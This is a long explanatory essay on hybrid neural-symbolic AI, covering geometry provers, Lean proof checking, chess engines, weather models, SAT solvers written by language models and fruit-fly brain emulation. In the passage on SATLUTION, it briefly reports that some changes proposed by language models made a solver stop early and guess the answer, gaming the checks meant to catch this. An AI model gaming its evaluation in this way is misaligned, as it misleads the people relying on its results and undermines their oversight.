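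AlphaGeometry2 has a much stronger network, and its results show how its network and search depend on each other. Chervonyi and colleagues tested it on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, written as 50 formal problems. The symbolic engine alone solved 16 and the full system solved 42, so 26 solutions needed extra points that the network suggests adding to the diagram. The network's most probable suggestions were enough for only 2 of those 26. Sampling 32 varied suggestions solved 9. The other 17 required a search that tried many sequences of suggestions in parallel and shared the facts it proved among them.

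TongGeometry, a rival system, also solved all 30 of the original problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) reports that a network that scores partial solutions by their promise was instrumental in solving the two hardest, from 2000 and 2008. Yet HAGeo solved the 2008 problem by adding only two points, each the foot of a perpendicular.

An ablation's result depends on what researchers put in place of the part they remove. AlphaGeometry solves ten fewer problems without its neural network, but no fewer when HAGeo's rules and a better engine replace the network. Sometimes the credit can't be divided between parts. Li and colleagues' engine solved 16 problems with both its rules and its algebra, and none when they removed either.

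The symbolic part was clearly the more important one in these systems, and nothing replaced it at the time. Chervonyi and colleagues report that two general reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, solved none of the 50 problems on their own. But general models soon made much better use of an engine. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, an agent that proposes intermediate claims as well as points, sends them to a symbolic engine and revises them based on the result. It solved 44 of the 50 after training on 13,000 geometry problems, while AlphaGeometry2 had trained on about 300 million.

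### Proof checkers in the rest of mathematics

Plane geometry is unusual in having an engine that can derive so much within seconds. Ju and Dong (2026) note in *AI for Mathematics* that systems like AlphaGeometry rely on such an engine and may not transfer to other areas without substantial changes. Elsewhere, the symbolic part is usually a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies steps that a person or model supplies. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the person or model writes the numbers as 2k and 2m and proposes k + m as half of their sum. Lean then confirms that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Proposing k + m plays the same role as adding a point in a geometry proof.

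*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing proofs in Lean. Lean shows which statements remain to be proved, a network suggests the next step, and a search follows the most promising suggestions. AlphaProof learns by reinforcement and is rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts. According to Nature Asia, DeepMind trained it on 80 million statements that a program had translated into Lean.

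Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the standard of a silver medallist. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem in 30 seconds by adding one point to the diagram. AlphaProof took up to three days to solve the other three, after people had translated the problems into Lean.

A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, within the contestants' time limit. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without Lean or a geometry engine. One of the five was a geometry problem, which HAGeo solved in under 20 seconds. A deduction engine could therefore still solve such a problem with very little compute, but it was no longer necessary. Neither company published the full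 details of its training, so symbolic programs may have helped at that stage.

Lean became important again in 2026, because models began to write proofs too long for people to check. In September, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this took 11 days of largely autonomous work, 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents at first lost track of the whole project, and made better progress with a platform that recorded which parts of the proof depended on which. Mathematicians had already supplied the main ideas for this proof, but the models had to find them for the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that followed.

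### Finding an answer and checking it

AlphaGeometry's engine finds every step of the proof except the added points. Lean's core, by contrast, only accepts or rejects the proofs it receives. Lean also has small search programs that can complete routine steps, but in the recent work a model controls when they run.

Removing the proof checker Lean after a model had finished its proof would not have changed the proof, but people would have had less reason to believe it. Removing Lean earlier could do more damage, because a rejected step shows the model where its argument fails, and accepted proofs determine the reward during training. A checker can therefore help a model find a proof without contributing any ideas. No published experiment seems to measure how much this feedback contributed to the proofs of autumn 2026.

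A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which a mistake in the definitions made a theorem weaker than the one in the company's paper. Lean would have accepted a proof of the weaker version. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, but people found most of the problems with the definitions only after building a tool to audit them.

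The same division of labour now applies to proofs about software, which can show that a program never fails in a particular way. In September 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* compares this work with the verification of seL4, an operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years.

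These proofs have a limited scope. One set shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, on any input up to a certain size. It doesn't show that the library does everything its users want. Within that scope, the guarantee is much stronger than a model's prediction that the code is safe. The guarantee comes from the symbolic part of the system, although the model did the work that used to take experts years.

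### The case for calling these systems hybrids

Supporters of hybrid AI see much of this as their success. Belle and Marcus argue that making neural networks bigger is not enough, because large models still struggle with reliable symbolic reasoning. They expect hybrids to be most useful where a system needs structured knowledge and people need to understand and trust its answers.

Marcus makes the same case about Claude Code in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He points to a 3,167-line file in its source code, which leaked in spring 2026. The file consists largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He argues that Anthropic wrote these rules by hand because language models are too erratic for the job, and that Claude Code is better because it is a hybrid, not because of scale. He also counts AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and Code Interpreter, an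 OpenAI tool that lets a chatbot run programs, as hybrids. In his view, when a model calls code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work.

Marcus has more direct evidence from a robot experiment at Tufts University, which he discusses in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, which means moving a stack of blocks one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. With three blocks, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which were not part of its training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

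Supporters need results like this one, in which the hybrid handled a larger problem than those it had trained on. But Marcus concedes that its designers built it for this task, and that a general system would have to determine on its own what each task requires. The Tower of Hanoi has a few exact rules, so it suits a planner about as well as any task could.

### Why tool use may still be mainly learned

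Some deep learning researchers doubt that combining neural networks with symbolic methods makes sense. Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. The combination does pose a technical difficulty, because gradient descent follows a slope and a rule that either applies or doesn't provides no slope.

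When the symbolic part is a tool, such as Lean or a compiler, reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it needs only a reward for each attempt, not a slope through the tool. This makes tool use compatible with deep learning, but it also weakens Marcus's claim, because the model learns through training when to call a tool, what to send it and what to do with the answer. Just as an accountant who uses a calculator still does the accounts, an agent that writes and runs a program is, on this view, mainly a learned system, even if it could not have done the arithmetic reliably without the program.

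The length of Claude Code's rules is a poor measure of how much they contribute. A better test is to keep a strong model and simplify the program around it. Researchers behind SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing bugs in real software, did roughly this in 2025 with mini-SWE-agent. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, yet with a strong model it solved most of the problems in the benchmark's main version. Elaborate hand-written control may make an agent safer and more convenient, but the model did not need it to fix bugs.

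The program surrounding a model can still matter a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But that program only preserved the model's reasoning and did none itself, so the higher scores are weak evidence for symbolic AI.

Part of the disagreement is only about words. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, count AlphaGo as neurosymbolic because of its tree search, which they describe as a symbolic component inside a neural network. In Kautz's classification, the network is inside the search. If specialists can describe the same program either way, the label can't establish which part is responsible for its performance.

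### What would count against each view

A modern agent's success can't be evidence for or against hybrids if one side calls every system that makes tool calls a hybrid and the other calls every system with an important neural network deep learning. Each side needs to predict what would happen if researchers changed one part of a system and kept the rest.

Supporters of hybrids could claim that explicit symbolic programs do essential work while a system is solving a problem. This would be false if a model did as well without tools as with them, using similar compute, including on problems larger than any in its training. The English-language proofs of 2025 are evidence against the claim in contest mathematics, and the plans Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote without a planner are evidence against it in planning. But symbolic programs still need less compute to multiply long numbers or find the shortest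 delivery route than a frontier model reasoning in words.

The opposite claim is that nearly all of a hybrid system's success comes from learning. It would be weakened if a weak model with a good symbolic part beat a much stronger model without one, or if a program with no neural network matched the best learned systems. HAGeo came close to the second result in 2025, but only in plane geometry, where engineers could build on decades of work on deduction engines. A similar result in number theory or ordinary programming would be far stronger evidence against the claim, because nobody has an engine for those fields that can derive most of what follows from a problem.

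The most useful experiment for current frontier models would be to give them the research problems of autumn 2026 again under two conditions. In one, the model could submit each step to Lean as it worked. In the other, Lean would check only the finished proof. If the success rates were similar, Lean's role would be to certify proofs. If models did much worse without step-by-step checking, feedback from a symbolic program would be part of how they find proofs.

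## Methods without learning that are still in use, and who writes them

Contests in planning, puzzles and geometry measure what a method can do on a fixed set of problems. Engineers who need answers every day also care about what an answer costs and what happens when it is wrong. Methods without learning were the best available for decades in chess, weather forecasting and logic solving. Learned models have since changed all three fields, some much more than others.

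### Chess engines

Stockfish, an open-source program that has dominated computer chess, looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020 the score came from a formula experts wrote by hand. The formula counted material, with about one point for a pawn and nine for a queen, and adjusted the total for things like king safety.

The search method, called alpha-beta, skips moves that cannot affect the choice. Suppose the program has found a move for White that keeps the game level whatever Black does. It then tries a second move, and the first Black reply it examines wins White's queen. It can ignore Black's other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. With 35 legal moves in every position, there are 2.3 trillion possible sequences of eight moves (four by each side). If the program always tries the best moves first, alpha-beta has to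 score only about 3 million of them.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could take over the scoring of positions. They trained it on the scores that a moderately deep search gave millions of positions, so it predicts in one step roughly the score that search would give. Because a move changes only a few squares, the program recalculates only the affected part of the network. Even so, the network halved Stockfish's speed to about 50 million positions a second, according to *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. That was 500 times the speed of Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine that relies more heavily on its network.

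Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports an unusually clean comparison, because the search stayed the same and only the scoring changed. In 60,000 fast games against the version with the formula, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who is D points stronger should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The network's average of 0.63 corresponds to a lead of 93 points. In 40,000 slower games on eight processor threads, the lead was 89.

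At first the developers kept the formula for positions in which one side was well ahead in material. This made the program up to 10% faster and gained about 20 Elo, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. They removed the formula completely in version 16.1, in 2024, but kept the search. A network's score is only an estimate, and one overlooked capture can make it badly wrong. A search that looks far enough ahead will find the capture, and because the rules of chess are exact, looking ahead takes very little computation. This fits Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" better than Deep Blue did, since the developers removed the human chess knowledge and kept search and learning.

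### Weather forecasting

A traditional weather forecast is a simulation based on physics. The program divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and water to calculate the values a few minutes later, then repeats this until it has covered several days. The main physical model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has cells about 9 km across. If a wind of 10 metres per second blows from a cell at 14°C into one at 10°C, the air travels 4.5 km in 450 seconds, half the width of a cell. A simple scheme would therefore replace half the air in the second cell and set its temperature to 12°C. The model uses approximate formulas for clouds smaller than a cell.

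The simulation also needs a starting state, and no instrument measures every cell. A procedure called data assimilation combines new observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier, giving more weight to the more accurate source. If the forecast for a town is 14°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 11°C with a typical error of 1°C, the best estimate weights each by one over its squared error:

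(14/4 + 11/1) ÷ (1/4 + 1/1) = 11.6°C

Learned models replace the equations with a network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. ECMWF put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into daily use on 25 February 2025. On 1 July it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* found that AIFS's errors were 5% to 15% lower than IFS's for most variables, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the improvement gave up to a day of extra warning. AIFS was also substantially better at predicting where tropical cyclones would go, though it tended to underestimate their strength.

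ECMWF (2025) announced that the learned ensemble is more than ten times as fast as the physical system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Part of the energy saving comes from its coarser grid of 31 km. A physical model on the same grid would simulate about a twelfth as many columns of air and could take time steps more than three times as long, so it would need roughly 40 times less computation. On that estimate, the network itself accounts for a factor of about 25. The energy figure also leaves out training.

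AIFS still depends on physics-based modelling in two ways. First, ECMWF trained it on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining old observations with its physical model. Other groups also trained their models on ERA5, including NVIDIA's FourCastNet. Second, each new AIFS forecast starts from conditions that physics-based data assimilation supplies. Researchers are training networks to forecast directly from observations, which could remove the second dependence, but the operational system of 2025 still needed the physical one to run.

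ECMWF has also kept improving the simulation. Upgrades made at the end of 2024 raised its skill in 2025 by more than in any year for over a decade, and errors in temperature and wind near the ground fell by 10% in the ensemble. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, and the changes to IFS improved forecasts of sudden, heavy local rain, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* (2026). ECMWF considers IFS indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the ocean and land.

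### How a SAT solver works

Logic solvers have changed least. The best-known kind solves Boolean satisfiability, or SAT: given a formula made of true-or-false variables, is there any way to set them that makes the whole formula true? A small staffing problem is enough to show the method. A hospital has five rules for tonight's shift:

1. Ann or Dev has to work.
2. If Ann works, Bill has to work.
3. If Ann works, Carla has to work.
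4. Bill and Carla can't both work.
5. Eve or Carla has to work.

Modern solvers alternate between guessing and deducing, as *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) explains. Suppose the solver first guesses that Eve works, which forces nothing else. It then guesses that Ann works. Rules 2 and 3 now force Bill and Carla to work, which breaks rule 4. The solver traces this conflict to its guess about Ann alone, so it adds a sixth rule, that Ann does not work, and returns to the point before its first guess. Rule 1 now forces Dev to work. The solver guesses again that Eve works, leaves Bill and Carla off, and has a valid shift.

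Adding rules in this way is called clause learning, but it uses no training data. Each new rule follows logically from the old ones. A learned rule about three variables excludes an eighth of all possible assignments, so the solver never repeats that mistake elsewhere in the search.

Chip designers use SAT solvers to check that an optimised circuit still does what the original did. They write a formula that has a solution exactly when some input makes the two circuits give different outputs. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the circuits agree on every input. Testing can't establish this for a circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and trying a billion a second would take about 10²² years. SAT solvers are also used to verify software, draw up timetables and install compatible software packages, and some of the formulas have millions of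 variables.

A SAT solver's answer is also easy to trust. Anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the formula, and if the formula has no solution, the solver can write a proof that a small, separately verified program checks. The annual SAT Competition requires these proofs from every solver in its main track. A chip designer could not rely on a neural network that predicted "no solution" without proving it, even if the network were right 99% of the time.

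Extra computing power can help a solver surprisingly little. SAtRes, a solver research group in Karlsruhe, reports the results of the 2026 contest in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). The best parallel solver solved 300 formulas with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds for each formula. With 800 cores and 200 seconds, or five times as much computation, it solved 301. Better guesses are therefore valuable, and researchers have tried to produce them with machine learning. *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026) trained a network to choose the order in which a solver first guesses its variables. The network trained on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables and gave noticeable speed-ups on some that were five to ten times larger. Those are still tiny by industrial standards, and random formulas lack the regular structure of a circuit.

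### Solvers written by language models

Language models have contributed more by rewriting solvers than neural networks have by guiding them. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model proposes a change to the code, a computer compiles the new solver and times it on sample formulas, and the model uses the results to propose another change. The early system AutoSAT could change only a few parts of a simple solver. It beat MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only four.

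In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues applied the method to entire solvers with SATLUTION, a system built largely at NVIDIA. They gave Anthropic's Claude models the code of five entries from the 2024 contest. Every new version had to compile, handle 115 easy formulas, and give answers and proofs that passed an independent check. Versions that met these conditions then ran on the 2024 contest's 400 formulas, spread over 800 computers. After 70 rounds, the team tested the results on the 400 formulas of the 2025 contest, which had not been used in development. The best version solved 347. On the same machines, the contest's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The whole project cost less than $20,000, including under $2,000 for the language models.

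Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over solvers designed by people. But *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports that the winner's developers had also used a language model to improve their code, so the runner-up is probably the better baseline for human work. SATLUTION also needed a good deal of help from people, who wrote the checking programs and the initial rules, and in later rounds supplied high-level ideas because the models had too little knowledge of solver design. Without the initial rules, seven of 20 versions failed and eight were much worse. Some of the models' changes made a solver stop early and predict the answer, which the checks were meant to catch.

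A year later, Green and colleagues needed much less human steering. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to write a solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, where a family is a set of formulas from the same source. Each attempt took about an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. Many of the solvers identify the problem that the formula encodes and solve it directly. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves, without searching, that there are more rooks than rows.

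They compared each specialist with whichever of four recent contest winners did best on that family, using formulas the agent had not seen. The specialists won in 121 families. Their average score, which combines speed with a penalty for unsolved formulas, was 12 times better, or five times better when the time to check the answers was included. In one family, including that time turned a 917-fold advantage into a nearly fourfold disadvantage, because the specialist's proofs were quick to write but very slow to check.

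For 2026, the SAT Competition set up separate sub-tracks for solvers that AI has written or tuned, and barred them from the regular prizes (*Competition Tracks*). Green and colleagues report that a general solver assembled from more than a hundred of their specialist solvers won the SAT track that year. The regular winner of the main track was satsuma-iter+kissat.

### Planning programs and AlphaEvolve

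Language models can also write programs for planning problems such as delivering packages by truck. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models for a Python program that chooses the next action in any task of a given type, rather than for a plan. For deliveries, such a program might unload any package that has arrived, load any package that is waiting, and otherwise drive to the nearest city with something to do. Once written, the program handles hundreds of objects without calling the model again.

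These programs solved 563 of 900 tasks from the 2023 planning competition's domains, while LAMA, a leading hand-written planner, solved 557. The programs solved every task in six of the ten domains but none in Floortile or Sokoban, where a simple routine is not enough. When Chen and colleagues used small practice tasks to decide whether to run a program alone or combine it with search, the total rose to 630. Some delivery plans were up to 100 times as long as LAMA's, because the program sometimes chose actions at random and then undid them.

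Language models can also improve the code that a planner uses to estimate the distance to its goal. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) used a language model to evolve estimates that work for any type of task. With the same simple search, the best new estimate solved 368 of 720 tasks, and the best of 19 existing estimates solved 352. The gain is small, but experts had been improving the existing estimates for more than two decades.

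The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Like Imbue's ARC solver, it uses Gemini to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. It also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred the formula to a network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could read and debug it.

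Programming contests suggest how general this skill has become. An agent from Sakana AI, which cost about $1,300 to run, won a four-hour optimisation contest with a program based on simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. At the 2025 world finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, a person narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the optimisation division. A year later an OpenAI model easily beat the best human programmers, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

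### Rival or product?

A neural network is needed to create a specialist SAT solver, but not to run it. Whether the solver counts as a rival to deep learning depends on whether the comparison is between finished programs or the methods used to produce them.

A program that doesn't learn can still compete with neural networks for a particular task. Google, for example, could have used a network to assign jobs to machines but chose a formula instead. If language models make such formulas cheap to write, companies may use neural networks for fewer tasks than they do now and call a frontier model only when they need a new program.

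Deep learning models write these programs. Green and colleagues examined 567 of their specialist solvers and found only published algorithms in new combinations. An expert could have written any of them, but hardly anyone would spend months on a solver for rook puzzles. The trained model reduced the work enough to make it worth doing. The claim that these solvers contain nothing learned from data is also a little strained. SATLUTION kept the changes that did well on 400 formulas and discarded the rest, which resembles training, except that the result is readable code instead of a list of parameters.

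A symbolic rival would have to produce such programs without a trained network. AlexNot attempts this for ARC puzzles, but it is far behind. Each of the new programs also works only on its own type of problem, and most of Green and colleagues' specialists return "unknown" for a formula from another family.

AI agents make rules less expensive to write, and could now do much of the constant revision that XCON needed at very little cost. Green and colleagues expect their approach to work where a task has many distinct kinds of input, a measurable goal and answers that a computer can check quickly. A computer can't quickly check answers that depend on common sense, so making code less expensive to write would not have saved Cyc.

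### What continued use shows, and what it hides

Chip designers still rely on SAT solvers, which is good evidence that the solvers are dependable. A missed error in a chip can cost millions, so designers have a strong reason to switch if something better appears. Their reliance on the solvers is weaker evidence that nothing better exists, because the surrounding software is often built around them.

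Green and colleagues put specialist solvers into five real systems. On formulas taken from those systems, the specialist solvers could be much faster than general ones. Once installed, they beat the existing tools on new problems in only two of the five systems, both for checking circuits. Some of the other systems save time by accepting the solver's answer without a proof, while the specialist solvers always produce one. Two tools for verifying software keep a solver running and give it a series of related questions, which the specialist solvers can't yet handle. Conda, which installs software packages, can use a custom solver that avoids translating the problem into SAT. Further engineering could remove most of these obstacles, and none of them limits what the new solvers can deduce.

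Switching was far easier in chess. The network fitted into the same place in the program as the formula, volunteers could test it over tens of thousands of games, and mistakes harmed nobody. Stockfish turned it on by default within a month. A weather service can't change so quickly, since its forecasts feed into flood warnings, flight plans and electricity trading. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for those users. Finney (2026), in *Comparing AI and NWP operational forecasts for the energy sector*, calls the learned models' overall statistics impressive but says their practical usefulness is less clear. A forecaster warning a coastal town about a cyclone needs to know how strong the wind will be, and AIFS tends to underestimate it.

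Whether a specialised solver is worth writing also depends on how often it will be used. In Green and colleagues' simulations, ordinary solvers were usually the better choice for small batches of formulas, because writing a specialised one takes time. For most formula families, some form of specialisation became the best choice only above about 2,000 formulas. A company with fifty would be right to keep its old solver, even if a faster one could be ready in an hour and a half.

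## Running models of mapped brains: worm, fly, fish and mouse

Whole-brain emulation derives a program from an animal's brain instead of writing it by hand or training it on data. Researchers map how the brain's neurons connect, then run a model based on the map on a computer. They have now done this for most of a fruit fly's brain, so they can check how much of the fly's ability the model reproduces.

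### Simulation and emulation

An emulation, unlike a simulation, has to reproduce a brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which would only be a simulation. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

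The report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives minimum conditions for calling a model an emulation:

- It covers approximately all the neurons. For a "whole brain", this means at least 95% of them.
- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses.
- It includes different types of cell.
- Each neuron is at least a point neuron, a unit that has a voltage but no shape.
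- It runs on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send.

A model can meet all of these criteria and still be inaccurate, since accuracy depends on how well its predictions match the animal. The criteria don't include plasticity, so a model could also qualify without being able to learn.

### How researchers map a brain

The largest complete brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, is the connectome of a male fruit fly, published in September 2026. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, describe how they made it. The main steps are much the same for any brain:

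1. Preserve. Researchers fix the dead animal's nervous system with chemicals and stain it with heavy metals, which show up under an electron microscope.
2. Slice and image. Seven microscopes worked for 13 months. They produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres across, from less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre of tissue.
3. Trace. Neural networks follow each neuron's branches through the images, and software marks the synapses. About 82% of the synapses it marked were real, and it found about 81% of the real ones.
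4. Proofread. People join broken pieces of neurons and separate neurons that the software has merged. This took about 44 person-years, or half an hour per neuron.
5. Build the connection matrix. This is a table with a row and a column for every neuron, and each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. Software also predicts which chemical each neuron releases, which suggests whether it excites its targets or inhibits them.

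The finished map has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, joined to the brain through the neck. Researchers can therefore trace a signal from the eyes to the legs, which a map of the brain alone doesn't allow.

Even this map is incomplete. Berg and colleagues could assign both ends to proofread neurons for only 40% of connections. They assigned 94% of the sending ends but only 42% of the receiving ends. Deep learning did most of the tracing, so brain emulation already depends on it for data.

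### Running one neuron

A connection matrix doesn't do anything until someone adds a rule for how neurons respond to their inputs. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming spikes push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used these equations:

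dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V is its resting level, −52 millivolts (mV). The variable g is the push from recent incoming spikes. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage responds, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the push fades. Each incoming spike adds 0.275 mV to g for every synapse between the sending and receiving neurons, or subtracts that amount if the sender is inhibitory. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike affects the next neurons 1.8 milliseconds later.

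Suppose an excitatory neuron has 100 synapses onto this one, and its spikes arrive at 0 and 5 milliseconds. Each spike adds 27.5 mV to g. If the computer works in one-millisecond steps, g loses a fifth of its value at each step, and the voltage changes by a twentieth of the difference between g and the voltage's height above rest. Starting from rest, the voltage first rises by 27.5/20, or about 1.4 mV.

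| Time (milliseconds) | Push, g (mV) | Voltage, v (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 (first spike) | −52.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 |
| 3 | 14.1 | −48.8 |
| 4 | 11.3 | −48.3 |
| 5 | 9.0 + 27.5 = 36.5 (second spike) | −47.9 |
| 6 | 29.2 | −46.3 |
| 7 | 23.4 | −45.1 |
| 8 | 0 (reset) | Passes −45, fires, returns to −52.0 |

The first spike alone would have raised the voltage only to about −47.5 mV. The neuron fires because the second spike arrives before the effect of the first has leaked away. A brain model does this calculation for every neuron at every step, and each neuron that fires changes g in all the neurons it connects to.

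### What a model of the fly brain predicted

Shiu and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, an earlier map of a female fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same threshold, resting level and timing, all taken from earlier research. The only number they fitted was the strength of each synapse, 0.275 mV. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

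They then switched on sensory neurons in the model, recorded which other neurons fired, and compared the results with those from living flies. Researchers can use light to switch chosen neurons on or off in flies with the right genetic changes. The work covered how flies extend the proboscis to feed and how they groom their antennae.

The model's behavior depended on its wiring. With the real connectome, sugar-sensing neurons activated the feeding motor neuron in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 runs.

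In their largest test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them did. The model was right in 101 of 106 cases, or 95%, but because only 14 types had any effect, always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% if this mostly negative set is excluded.

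Some of the model's correct predictions were new. Researchers had thought that Ir94e taste neurons helped attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both parts. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same target, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the target, which nobody could have inferred from the synapse counts. Inhibitory neurons between the second group and the target may explain the difference.

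In the model, a neuron without input never fires, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model therefore misses any behaviour that begins when one inhibitory neuron silences another. It also wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea plays no part in feeding. Further experiments suggested that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. The results also depend on the assumption that glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies, always inhibits them. When Shiu and colleagues assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

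This model falls slightly short of an emulation by the conditions above, because it includes about 91% of the neurons in FlyWire's published map and its neurons all behave identically, apart from being excitatory or inhibitory. It is still impressive that so crude a model, with one fitted number, predicted the results of experiments nobody had done.

### Eon's fly with a body

The model had no body, so its motor neurons fired without moving anything. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Philip Shiu works, connected the model to a simulated body. In the company's video, a fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, published by Human Progress, includes the claim that this was the first time a whole-brain emulation had completed the loop from perception to action.

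Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest and explains how the loop works. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. It runs the model for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. One sets walking speed, two control turning, and others start grooming or feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

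The neurons that Eon reads send simple commands to separate controllers, which move the legs and had been trained to imitate how real flies walk. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also means that the brain model didn't produce the walking, which was the most lifelike part of the video. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon used only a few of them, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. The fly's visual system was running too, but Eon calls it "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

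The brain model did determine when the fly fed and groomed. Shiu and colleagues had already tested both behaviours in a brain model without a body, so the demonstration adds less evidence about the brain than the video suggests. Eon itself warns against treating the fly as proof that wiring alone can produce an animal's full range of behaviour.

### Flies that play video games

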